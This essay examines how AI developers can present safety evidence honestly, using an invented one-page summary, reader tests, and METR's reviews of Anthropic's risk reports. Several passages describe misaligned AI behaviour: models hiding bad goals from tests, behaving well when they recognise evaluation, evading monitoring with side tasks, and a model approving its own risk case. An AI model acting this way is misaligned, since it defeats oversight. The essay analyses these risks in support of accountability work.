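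A summary can mislead without containing anything false. "Professional testers attacked our filter for a week and never got through" could be true of a filter that fails 17% of the time. Anthropic's "0 of 16" summary of its staff survey was similarly reassuring. A company writing about its own product will usually find good reasons to prefer reassuring facts, and it has more excuses to leave out unfavorable ones when the page is short.

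The drug facts box is an example of a summary whose author isn't trying to sell anything. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a 2026 review that Woloshin co-wrote, reproduces the box for aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The box shows that in the two main trials combined, the drug had no meaningful benefit for memory, reasoning or daily functioning, and it gives figures for serious harms such as brain swelling or bleeding.

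AI developers will mostly write their own pages, but they can make it harder to flatter themselves by fixing the layout before they have the results and using it for every model. One row should hold the strongest evidence against the claim, and somebody outside the company could choose that evidence. If it is weak, the developer can explain why and doesn't need to exaggerate it to look fair.

The developer also shouldn't measure success by how reassured people feel, because a page that makes people much more confident in a model without improving their understanding is an advertisement. In Brick and colleagues' experiment, the table improved understanding without changing people's decisions or their trust in the information.

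### Entries too abstract for outsiders

Dutch public bodies publish registers of the algorithms they use, with a short entry on each. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied one city's entry on Avola, a program that applies welfare rules to advise caseworkers on who is eligible for benefits. They worked with four city employees, two staff of the municipal ombudsman (who handles citizens' complaints) and two people from civil society organisations. Six of the eight annotated a map of the system, adding what was missing and marking what they could not understand.

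The researchers concluded that the information was too abstract to mean much to outsiders. For example, the city listed its assessments of the program's effects on privacy and fundamental rights simply as "Yes". Readers could not tell who had carried them out, when, or what they had found. The researchers were able to read the rights assessment, which showed that nobody was counting errors, a fact readers could not learn from the "Yes". The assessment's answer to a question about how the city measured errors was that they happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached".

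The entry also stressed that a caseworker always makes the final decision. One participant noted that it left out the conditions under which caseworkers decide. For instance, they might be short of time or have to justify any departure from the program's advice. Someone from the ombudsman's office said the register gives "the illusion of explanatory power".

This study was small, covered a single entry, and included no ordinary citizens. But since people who handle such complaints professionally could not work out what the entry meant, someone who had lost their benefits would probably do no better. An AI company that writes "External testing: yes" makes the same mistake, and should instead say what the testers found.

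The participants wanted different things. The civil society staff asked what kind of algorithm it was and whether the assessments covered the current version, while the ombudsman's staff cared more about what happened to applicants. Some Dutch critics have therefore suggested writing registers for watchdogs instead of citizens. The same could be argued for AI, since journalists and specialists will explain the long documents to everyone else, but they also introduce errors, as they did when retelling the Mythos Preview card. Similarly, Sullivan and colleagues argue that people who can't follow an agency's environmental documents turn to newspapers, consultants and interest groups, which may describe the project inaccurately. A page written for citizens, with references for specialists, can serve both groups.

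### A one-page layout

The page below has six parts. The company, the model and all the figures are invented.

| Part | Larch 3 and dangerous viruses (invented example) |
| --- | --- |
| What we claim | People with no laboratory training can't get significant help from Larch 3 in growing a dangerous virus. This covers the public version, with its filter on, until 30 June 2027. It does not cover trained biologists, other weapons or cyberattacks. (Full report, page 12) |
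| Our main reasons | Testers made 300 attempts to get past the filter, using 12 different methods. All of them failed (page 41). We also close any account after five blocked attempts (page 58). |
| The strongest evidence against us | With the filter off, Larch 3 correctly explained 71 of 100 failed virus experiments. Virologists averaged 60 (page 33). Our claim therefore depends on the filter, which could still fail in up to 1 of every 100 attempts like our testers' (page 42). In a trial, one person opened 20 accounts in a week and we did not notice (page 60). |
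| What we have withheld | The wording of the 12 methods, because people could copy it. Our claim depends on those methods being a hard test. Two biosecurity specialists from outside the company read them and agreed that they were (page 44). |
| What would change our conclusion | One confirmed case of somebody getting past the filter for help with a dangerous virus. We would then stop Larch 3 from answering any question about growing viruses until we had fixed the filter and tested it again (page 63). |
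| Where to object | Use the form at the front of the full report. You don't need technical knowledge. We publish every objection and reply within 30 days. |

Readers can find a serious objection using only this page. Someone with 20 accounts gets 100 attempts before the company closes the last account. If the filter fails once in 100 attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63%. To answer this objection, the company would have to get better at spotting linked accounts, test the filter much more, or weaken its claim. An advertisement would have left out the trial with the 20 accounts, so readers could not have raised the objection.

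Some simplifications in a summary matter more than others. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehoods" for statements that aren't literally true but are true enough to help people understand. They advise looking for these statements and checking that each is true enough for the decision at hand.

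One simplification on the Larch 3 page would probably fail that check. The limit of 1 in 100 holds only if the 300 attempts were independent. If they were small variations on 12 methods, they may provide little more evidence than 12 independent attempts, and the filter could fail up to 22 in 100 times. The company should put both figures on the page or test more methods.

### Testing the page on readers

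Asking people whether a page is clear is not enough to test whether they understood it. In Brick and colleagues' experiment, people who read the text felt as well informed as those who had the table, though they had understood less. The study of interactive model cards also had the weakness of relying on opinions, in its case those of analysts.

Barrett and colleagues propose a stricter approach for people who decide whether to use an AI system, such as a chief executive. The decision-maker should be able to:

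- reason from the evidence to the claim
- explain the argument in their own words
- predict what would happen to it if something changed
- challenge it with plausible objections
- revise it, by working out how it would have to change to support the decision

The researchers tried the method on an invented robotics company and wrote tests for each ability, but nobody has taken the tests yet. They suspect prediction will be especially important.

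Members of the public don't have to approve anything, so a test for them can be much shorter. Three of the five abilities cover most of what they need in order to object. For Larch 3, the test might be:

| Task | Question | A correct answer | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explain the claim | "What is the company claiming, and what is it not claiming?" | Mentions untrained people, viruses and the filter, and doesn't call the model safe in general | 80 of 100 readers |
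| Predict a case | "Somebody opens 20 accounts and makes five attempts from each. What might happen, and why?" | One attempt could well succeed, because the filter may sometimes fail and the company may not notice the accounts | 80 of 100 readers |
| Name the weakest step | "If the claim is wrong, which part of the argument is most likely to be at fault?" | Any part that a specialist accepts as weak, with a reason | 60 of 100 readers |

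The pass marks are suggestions, and the third is lower because the task is harder. All three questions need written answers, because half of the readers would get a yes-or-no question right by guessing.

The developer should start by having five to ten people read the page aloud and say where they get stuck, then revise it and repeat with new people until the obvious problems are gone. The main test would need about 300 adults in three equal groups. The first group should match the general population in age and education, and the second should have a particular stake in the claim, such as hospital staff. The page should pass in both groups. The third group should read the introduction to the full report instead, so that the developer can tell whether the page is any better.

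A hundred readers per group is enough for a useful answer. If 80 of them explain the claim correctly, the true share is probably between 71% and 87%. If only 20 people read it and 16 explain it correctly, the true share could be from 58% to 92%. The cost is small for an AI company. Brick and colleagues paid people the equivalent of £5 for about 12 minutes. At that rate, 300 readers would cost £1,500, plus the cost of marking their explanations.

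A company could still game the test by writing the page around the questions, so someone outside the company should write the questions after the page is finished. That person should also mark the answers without knowing which document each reader was given. The company should publish all the results, including those for drafts that failed.

Barrett and colleagues also ask decision-makers to list what they do not understand and judge whether the decision depends on it. Readers of a one-page summary could do the same by marking each sentence that puzzles them and noting whether it affects what they think of the claim. The developer can then fix only the sentences that do. In the researchers' own trial, writing such lists led team members to admit gaps in their understanding of an argument they had spent weeks developing.

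The developer could also test whether readers' confidence depends on the results the page reports. It could give some readers an altered version, in which 30 of the 300 attempts to get past the filter succeeded, and then ask all the readers how safe they think the model is. If those who saw the altered version are as confident as the rest, the page reassures people whatever the results are, and the developer should rewrite it. The developer should tell those who saw the false figures about them afterwards.

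### Summaries written by AI

Many people who want to know what is in a 186-page report will ask a chatbot, and developers will be tempted to have their own models draft the official summary. Published studies of AI-written summaries have found some worrying errors, though the studies tested old models.

In 2024, Australia's corporate regulator compared its staff's summaries of submissions to a parliamentary inquiry with summaries by an AI model, Llama 2. Assessors who did not know that AI was involved gave the staff's summaries 81% of the available marks and the model's 47%. They found that the model's summaries often missed emphasis, nuance and context.

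In 2025, the philosophers Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee had ten language models write thousands of summaries of scientific papers, and checked whether the conclusions had become broader than the originals. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to overgeneralise, for instance by turning "the treatment was effective in this study" into "the treatment is effective". Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made them overgeneralise more.

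Today's models are much more capable than any of these, so the error rates probably no longer apply. But overgeneralising would do the most damage here. It turns "none of the 16 methods worked" into "the filter blocks attempts to misuse the model", which removes what a critic would dispute. The result is fluent and plausible, so readers have no reason to suspect anything is missing.

Barrett and colleagues worry about a related problem inside companies, where AI-generated documents may look coherent even though nobody really understands the argument. Their tests include having people defend the argument without help from AI, and showing them a plausible AI-written text with a logical flaw to see whether they notice it. A developer could give both tests to the staff who sign off the one-page summary.

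An AI model could still write a first draft or list every qualification in the full report that the short version leaves out. A person should then check each sentence against the page it cites, looking especially for missing conditions, dates and sample sizes. The finished version should go through the same reader test as one written by hand. The developer's own model shouldn't be the only model that checks it, since a company has as much interest in what its model writes about its safety as in what its press office writes.

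## Using outside reviewers whom the public can judge

Someone who understands a one-page summary still can't check whether the tests behind it were hard, or whether the company left out a bad result. Most people have to rely on a reviewer for that, so they need a way to decide which reviewers to trust. Philosophers have studied the same question about doctors, economists and climate scientists.

### How a layperson can judge an expert

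In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how somebody without training could choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman listed five sources of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give, including how well each answers the other
- whether other experts agree
- what people qualified to assess experts think of them, which includes their credentials
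- their interests and biases
- their past record

A novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other ignores them, but this may only show who is the better debater. An expert's past record is more useful than it seems, because people can often check a prediction they could not have made themselves. For example, someone who knows no astronomy can see whether an eclipse happened on the predicted day.

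Goldman was wary of simply counting experts. A second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert would have agreed with the first whatever the truth was. The same goes for an external reviewer who agrees with a developer. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a model's risk really is low, as its developer claims, and a reviewer then agrees with the developer. If this reviewer accepts true claims 95% of the time and false ones 20% of the time, the reader's 80% should rise to 95%:

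**(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.95**

If the reviewer accepts false claims as readily as true ones, the reader should stay at 80%.

In 2011, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed criteria for judging scientists' testimony, using climate change as an example. She said laypeople should check whether a scientist has expertise in the right field, is honest (with no conflicts of interest or history of misleading people), and handles evidence responsibly, for instance by submitting to peer review and answering critics instead of repeating a refuted claim. They should then check whether the scientists who meet these criteria agree. Anderson thought anyone with an ordinary education and web access could do this for climate change.

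The public will find it much harder to judge experts on AI risk than on climate change. Climate science has thousands of researchers and a broad consensus, whereas only a few organisations have seen frontier developers' private evidence, and there are no settled methods for interpreting it. People also judge credentials unevenly. In 2011, Dan Kahan and colleagues showed volunteers the credentials of fictional scientists and found that people were much more likely to accept a scientist as an expert when the scientist's position suited their own values. A reviewer with good credentials can also have a hidden conflict of interest. Tobacco companies paid well-qualified scientists for decades, and the public could discount their testimony only after learning who had paid them.

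### What a review should disclose

Readers need facts to apply Goldman's and Anderson's criteria. Five cover most of what they need, and a reviewer can give them in half a page. The wording below is for Larch 3, the invented model from the one-page example.

| Fact | Why it matters | What the reviewer might write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who paid | Shows the reviewer's interests | "We took no money from the company. It gave us free use of the model, worth about $40,000." |
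| What the reviewer saw | Limits what the reviewer could have found | "We read the full report and 200 of the 300 test transcripts. We asked for the account-monitoring logs and did not get them." |
| Who could veto or edit | Shows whether a bad verdict could have reached the public | "The company could remove trade secrets but not block publication. It removed two paragraphs, which did not affect our conclusions." |
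| Where the reviewer disagreed | Lets readers compare the two sides' arguments | "We think one week of attacks was too short to support the claim about the filter." |
| Past record | Shows whether the reviewer ever objects, and how often it is wrong | "We have reviewed four of this company's models and rejected its conclusion once. Last year we missed a flaw that a customer found within a month." |

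These facts belong at the top of the review, since most readers will never reach an appendix.

### METR's three reviews of the misalignment argument

METR has three times reviewed Anthropic's argument that misaligned models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. It started with the pilot report in October 2025. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* followed in March 2026, and Jurkovic and colleagues wrote the third review in October 2026. METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it free use of their models.

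| | October 2025 | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Chiefly Mythos 5 and Model 2 |
| Access | Full report, draft staff review, sample test data, other internal evidence, interviews | Full report, draft staff review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Anthropic's internal version of the report only |
| Anthropic's rights over publication | Not given in the summary; METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist | Not given in the summary | Could veto the review or redact any part; did neither |
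| Main disagreement | The model might reason towards bad goals without writing it down | The model might behave well because it recognises tests, and there was little evidence on the limits of its abilities | The evidence was too weak to rule out misalignment confidently |
| Verdict | Agrees that the risk is very low | Agrees that the risk is "very low but not negligible" | Best guess is that the risk is low |

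In October 2025, METR revised its review and Anthropic revised its report as they exchanged comments. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor. Part of the decrease came from Anthropic improving its report, but the public can't see the removed issues, so it can't tell which ones Anthropic fixed and which ones it persuaded METR to drop.

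METR was more open about this in March. Anthropic had changed its report during the review, so METR published separate reviews of the February and March versions and recommended that people read its review of the February version. It also marked each issue it had dropped or downgraded because of something Anthropic told it privately.

One of these exchanges concerned experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have known about these problems.

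The October 2026 review had the narrowest access of the three and was the most critical. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Readers could learn only from the review that examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

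### Accepting the conclusion but faulting the reasoning

In its first two reviews, METR gave Anthropic's main claims one grade for whether it agreed with them and another for whether the reasoning supported them. The tallies of both grades diverged from the overall verdict.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims graded | 16 | 15 |
| Claims METR fully agreed with | 14 | 9 |
| Claims with a significant problem in the reasoning | 3 | 8 |
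| Agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion | Yes | Yes |

A reader who followed only the overall verdict would have missed that METR found far more wrong with the second argument, though the comparison is rough because the models and some of the claims had changed. In March, METR was "uncertain" about one of the most important claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

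A reviewer can agree with a developer's conclusion for different reasons. An inspector might believe a bridge is safe because heavy lorries have crossed it for weeks, even after finding mistakes in the engineers' calculations, but those mistakes would still be a reason to worry about the engineers' next bridge. METR's agreement in March relied partly on Opus 4.6's clean record in public use, which a developer deciding whether to release a new model doesn't have. METR reached a similarly mixed verdict on automated research in May. Its main reason in October, that the models were not capable enough, will become weaker as models improve.

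Headlines tend to lose this distinction. "Outside reviewer agrees Anthropic's risk is low" and "Reviewer calls Anthropic's safety report far from adequate" would both be accurate headlines for the October review, yet they leave opposite impressions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, kept both halves with the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". A developer that cites a review should do the same, and Anthropic could have written:

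> METR's best guess is that the risk is low, mainly because today's models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It does not think our evidence is good enough to rule out misalignment with confidence.

### The case against relying on METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered "No" in the subtitle and gave several reasons.

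Gyges's most serious objection is about personal relationships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

METR also has closer financial ties to Anthropic than it appears to, according to Gyges. It takes no cash from AI companies, but they give it millions of dollars' worth of free model use. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, and it supported the organisation from which METR split off. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Karnofsky also co-wrote the pilot risk report that METR reviewed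 in October 2025 (Bowman and colleagues). Gyges suspects that a more recent $10 million, which reached METR through a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, was always meant for METR, but admits having no proof, and the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it.

Gyges has two further objections. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, so METR couldn't even record everything the company does. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't deny access to its supervisors.

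### What METR and Anthropic say

METR promises to reduce its conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in its assessments. It refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so a quarrel with Anthropic would threaten its access much more than its ability to pay salaries. Its website lists 25 technical staff, which may be more than Gyges had in mind but is still far too few to supervise a company of Anthropic's size.

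In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had never meant to present itself as an auditor or as a source of "meaningful oversight or accountability". Gyges's objection therefore applies most strongly to Anthropic's comparison with bank supervisors.

Anthropic announced its new arrangements on 15 October, a month after Gyges's post. It said evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance. It decides what falls within those categories, and in November it removed most of the evidence that METR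 had found most informative.

These terms remove the veto that Anthropic held over the October review, but they don't address social ties or make METR's access harder to revoke. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Reviewers from different social circles would help with the problem of social ties if more than one of them examined the same claim. Anthropic also plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

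An outside reviewer can be useful even before it reaches a verdict. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had got into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic found three. While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, staff noticed a set the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it.

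That incident also shows that a reviewer can do little about things the developer doesn't know. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model whose risk METR assessed in March. Anthropic hadn't found the incident by then, so METR could not have taken it into account.

Since October 2025, METR has published five reviews of sections of Anthropic's risk reports, and it agreed with the stated level of risk every time. This record is hard to interpret because the risk may have been low each time, or METR may have been too friendly to object. Its criticisms are some evidence that it wasn't too friendly. One of its staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

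Readers can partly allow for the social ties. Somebody with friends at a company has a reason to soften criticism, so the criticism that METR publishes anyway deserves full weight, while its agreement with the company deserves somewhat less. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, suggests that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can, which would be a more lasting remedy. Outsiders would still have to trust that METR isn't lying, but they could check its judgement and notice if an evaluator was too friendly. Gyges's suggestion that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public is also sensible, and METR can now afford it.

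### Auditors, bank examiners and government institutes

Other kinds of reviewer have their own problems with independence.

| Reviewer | Who pays | Can the company end the review? | Rules on personal ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Donors, while AI companies give free use of models | Yes | Its own policy |
| AI Security Institute | Mainly British taxpayers | Yes, because companies give access voluntarily | Civil service rules |
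| Auditor of a listed American company | The company | It can change auditors but can't do without one | Law bars owning the client's shares, or having close family in key financial jobs there |
| American bank examiner | Often the banks, through compulsory fees | No | Law restricts loans from the bank, and senior examiners must wait a year before working for it |

METR is stricter about money than auditors, who earn their income from the companies they audit. Such fees contributed to a well-known accounting failure at the energy company Enron. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. In 2002, Congress responded by barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also required the partner in charge of an audit to step down after five years,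 and members of the audit team to wait a year before taking a top financial job at the client.

An AI developer could copy one auditing rule without waiting for a law. When a listed American company dismisses its auditor, it has to announce this within four business days, disclose any recent disagreements between them, and ask the auditor for a public letter stating whether it accepts the company's account. If Anthropic promised to do the same for METR, it could still end METR's access, but it would have to tell the public and give METR a chance to dispute its account.

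Government institutes don't need a company's money, but their governments may want its investment. For example, Britain signed a partnership agreement with Anthropic in February 2025. METR also lists Britain's AI Security Institute as a funder, so the public shouldn't treat agreement between the two as fully independent. Even legal powers don't guarantee a tough reviewer. In 2009, the finance professor David Beim studied the Federal Reserve Bank of New York at its request and found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

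### Reviews by the developer's own staff and its own model

Anthropic published two reviews with its pilot report in October 2025, one by METR and one by two of its own employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. Staff reviewers know the company's systems and where its weak points are likely to be. Their drafts also helped METR, which read them for its first two reviews. But the company pays them, and they may own shares in it, so they would fail Anthropic's own test of independence.

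Anthropic's August 2026 report follows its overall assessment of the risk from misaligned models with a section of about two pages called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". In it, one of the models being assessed comments on the case for trusting those models. Claude's approval is very weak evidence that the case is sound, because if the case is wrong and Claude does have hidden goals, it would have good reason to approve of a reassuring report or to criticise only harmless details.

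Claude's objections can still be valuable. If it points out that two claims contradict each other, people can compare the claims themselves, and it doesn't matter who noticed. The same is largely true of staff reviews. Developers should therefore publish such reviews as lists of possible faults, each with a reply, and never count them as independent support for the conclusion.

When a model writes a review, the company should also disclose which version wrote it, what instructions it received, what it could read, and whether anyone edited the result. The company should say how many reviews it generated, because it could generate 20 and publish only the most favorable. It could also ask another developer's model to review the report, although models trained on similar data may overlook the same faults.

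## Taking objections from the public and answering them

A nurse or a laboratory technician might think of objections that outside reviewers don't, but the developer will hear them only if it asks, and it can ignore them unless it is required to reply. American federal agencies have long experience with such a requirement. They have written environmental impact statements since 1970, and for most of that time they had to publish a draft of each one and answer the public's comments.

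### From first notice to court challenge

One recent statement was about an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency, had to decide whether to allow it. Under the rules of the time, an agency usually went through seven steps, most of which the House Natural Resources Committee (2024) lists in a memo:

1. Scoping: the agency announced that it would write a statement and asked the public what to study.
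2. Draft: it published its analysis of the project's likely effects and compared them with those of the alternatives, one of which had to be taking no action. For the railway, the Board compared three routes with not building at all.
3. Comment period: anyone could object for at least 45 days.
4. Response: the agency had to answer substantive comments, meaning those that gave a reason to doubt its facts, its methods or its choice of alternatives. It could change the project, study a new alternative, improve the analysis, correct an error, or explain why it was doing none of these.
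5. Final statement: it published the revised analysis with the comments and its replies, then normally waited 30 days.
6. Decision record: it stated what it had decided, which alternatives it had considered and how it would reduce the harm.
7. Court challenge: opponents could sue the agency for leaving out an important effect or studying it badly.

AI developers should copy the no-action alternative from environmental reviews. A developer that compares only three kinds of filter has already assumed that it will release the model, just as an agency that compares only three routes for a railway has assumed that the railway will be built. The developer should also explain what would happen if it waited three months, gave the model only to a few partners, or did not release it at all.

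Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, say that having to reply to public comments on environmental impact statements opened up agencies that used to decide things in private. They add that agencies often used the statements to justify a project's effects on people, although the purpose was to hold the agencies responsible for those effects. The work of replying has also grown. In 1977, the comments and replies on an oil storage site in Texas took up 15 pages. A statement from 2020 reported about 59,000 comments.

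### The law since 2025

Much of this procedure is now optional. The Council on Environmental Quality wrote the rules in 1978 under an order from President Carter. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the council withdrew the rules in April. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final.

The act of Congress behind the rules still applies. Agencies must still write statements, consider alternatives including no action, and invite comments when they first announce a statement, according to the Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). But the duties to publish a draft and answer comments on it came from the withdrawn rules. WilmerHale's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026) explains that Interior's bureaus no longer have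 to circulate drafts or ask for comments after the first notice, though they still may and some have. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* reports that other agencies have also made drafts optional.

The courts have also become more deferential to agencies. Opponents of the Utah railway argued that the Board should have studied the extra oil drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled against them 8–0. It described the law as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). It held that judges must give agencies substantial deference, and that the Board did not have to consider separate projects elsewhere (SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*).

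Courts ask whether the agency properly considered the issues it had to address, not whether they agree with its decision (Waters, *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*, 2026). Even when a statement is flawed, a court doesn't always have to cancel the approval while the agency repairs it (Perkins Coie, *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*). The law may soon change again, because on 1 December 2026 the House of Representatives sent Trump a bill that would set deadlines of one and two years for environmental reviews (EconoTimes, *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote*, 2026).

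An AI developer looking for a procedure to copy should use the older one, in which agencies had to show people a draft and reply to their objections.

### Whether comments change anything

The council and the Department of the Interior both invited comments on their own rule changes, with different results. The council received about 108,385 submissions, of which some 90,123 were form letters from organised campaigns and about 457 were unique. No submission changed the council's conclusion. It believed it no longer had the legal power to keep the rules, so arguments about their benefits could not have persuaded it. Some commenters complained that the exercise was meaningless because the withdrawal took effect 15 days after the comment deadline.

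Interior received more than 6,600 comments and made modest changes, such as restoring rules on how other agencies take part in a review. But it kept its main decision, to move most of its procedures from binding regulations into a handbook. Both agencies had published their changes as interim rules before asking for comments, and people who object that late can mostly hope to correct details.

Comments can matter more when a decision is still open. In 1998 the Department of Energy published a draft statement on Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which handles nuclear materials. Commenters raised the danger of wildfire, which an AI developer would call a missing threat model. The department added an analysis of it to the final statement, and the laboratory cleared trees around some of its most hazardous buildings. In May 2000 a wildfire burned thousands of acres of the site, and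 those buildings escaped.

Who comments also seems to matter. In a 2006 study of about 30 federal regulations and almost 1,700 comments, the political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that agencies tended to move the final rules toward what businesses wanted, but not toward what other commenters wanted.

This evidence supports only modest hopes for public comments, because Los Alamos is a single success and regulations differ from building projects. Comments can correct details and add dangers that an agency left out, but they seldom reverse a decision it has already made. Their full effect is hard to measure, because an agency that expects objections may improve a project before releasing a draft.

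### Who can demand an answer

Several governments and companies have adapted impact statements for AI. In an algorithmic impact assessment, the people responsible for an automated system write down its likely effects, usually before they start using it. Mehta and colleagues criticize Canada's version, which includes yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes are very high, with no room to elaborate. They think it may work mainly as a rubber stamp.

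Better questions help people notice dangers. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, had 38 students act as employees of a company developing a video chatbot and fill in one of three real assessment forms. Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for the product. Students also tended to pick up concerns that their form mentioned. Only one form had a question about children, and several students who used it became concerned about children. The study was small and the students were role-playing, but it suggests that people can easily miss a danger that their form leaves out.

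Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, argue that the content of the form matters less than who has to answer to whom. A developer can fill in an excellent form and then ignore what it wrote. If it answers only to a regulator, the regulator may gradually adopt the developer's view of what counts as harm, because the developer is the one measuring it. Metcalf and colleagues therefore want the public, as a third party, to have the power to challenge the regulator.

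In environmental law, opponents of a project usually sue the agency that accepted the impact statement, because it is much harder to get a court to hear a case against the company. Such lawsuits helped force agencies to consider whether they were putting polluting projects in poor and minority neighbourhoods. A presidential order eventually required this, though Trump has since revoked it.

Two cases show how a legal right to information helps people challenge automated decisions. Black video creators sued YouTube for restricting their content, but the court dismissed the case. Metcalf and colleagues think this was partly because the public had no documents showing how YouTube's filters worked. In Europe, data protection law entitles people to information about automated decisions. Ride-hailing drivers there took Uber and Ola to court over data on their earnings, job assignments and suspensions,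 and won.

People worried about an AI catastrophe are in a worse position than the video creators. American federal courts normally hear a case only if the plaintiff has a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen. Someone who thinks a model might help a terrorist next year has no such injury, so without a special law they probably couldn't demand an answer until after an attack.

### Comments on British reactor designs

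Britain's nuclear regulators let the public comment on a safety case while they are still examining it. A company that wants to build a new type of reactor in Britain can first ask the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the environmental regulators to assess the design. The assessment takes about four or five years. The company publishes its safety case online, without security details and trade secrets, and runs a website where anyone can comment. It replies to the comments, and the regulators see the comments and the replies. The process covers only the design, so people who think Britain doesn't need nuclear power have to raise that with the government.

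The company writes the replies knowing that the regulators will read them. If a comment reveals a real problem, the regulators can ask their own questions and withhold approval until they are satisfied. The Environment Agency also consults the public on its provisional conclusions, so people can object again after an independent body has examined the design.

An AI developer could easily copy the website, and could also send every objection and reply to the AI Security Institute, though the institute has no power to stop a release. A four-year timetable would not work for AI, because most models would be obsolete before the assessment ended. A reactor's safety case runs to thousands of pages, and few people could comment on it usefully without a short version like the Larch 3 page.

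### What people without technical training can add

Developers may doubt that non-experts have anything useful to say about a frontier model. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied scientists who made a similar assumption about sheep farmers. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. In June the British government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there and said the ban would last three weeks, but restrictions on some farms continued until 2012.

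The scientists had relied on studies of clay soils, which lock caesium in. Cumbria's hills have acidic, peaty soils, where plants keep taking it up. The farmers could not have known the chemistry, but they knew things about sheep that the scientists didn't. Researchers fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. Farmers warned that animals used to roaming the hills would lose condition in pens, and the researchers later abandoned the experiment for that reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs in the valleys, where there was far too little grass.

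In 2002, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans pointed out that the farmers were experts too, through years of experience rather than a degree. The case therefore shows that a safety argument can depend on facts that people outside the profession know better, not that anyone's opinion about caesium is as good as a scientist's. A developer's threat model contains many such facts, including how hospitals install updates and how beginners behave in a laboratory.

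Other objections are about how much risk is acceptable, so they don't depend on expertise. The developer needs to distinguish them from disputes over facts. The objections below are about an invented model, Larch 3.

| Objection | What is in dispute | What the company owes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Beginners often lose cultures to contamination. The model could spot that from a photograph, and you tested only text." | A fact | A new test, a correction, or evidence that the objection is wrong |
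| "You left out viruses that kill farm animals." | What the claim covers | A wider claim, or a reason for the omission |
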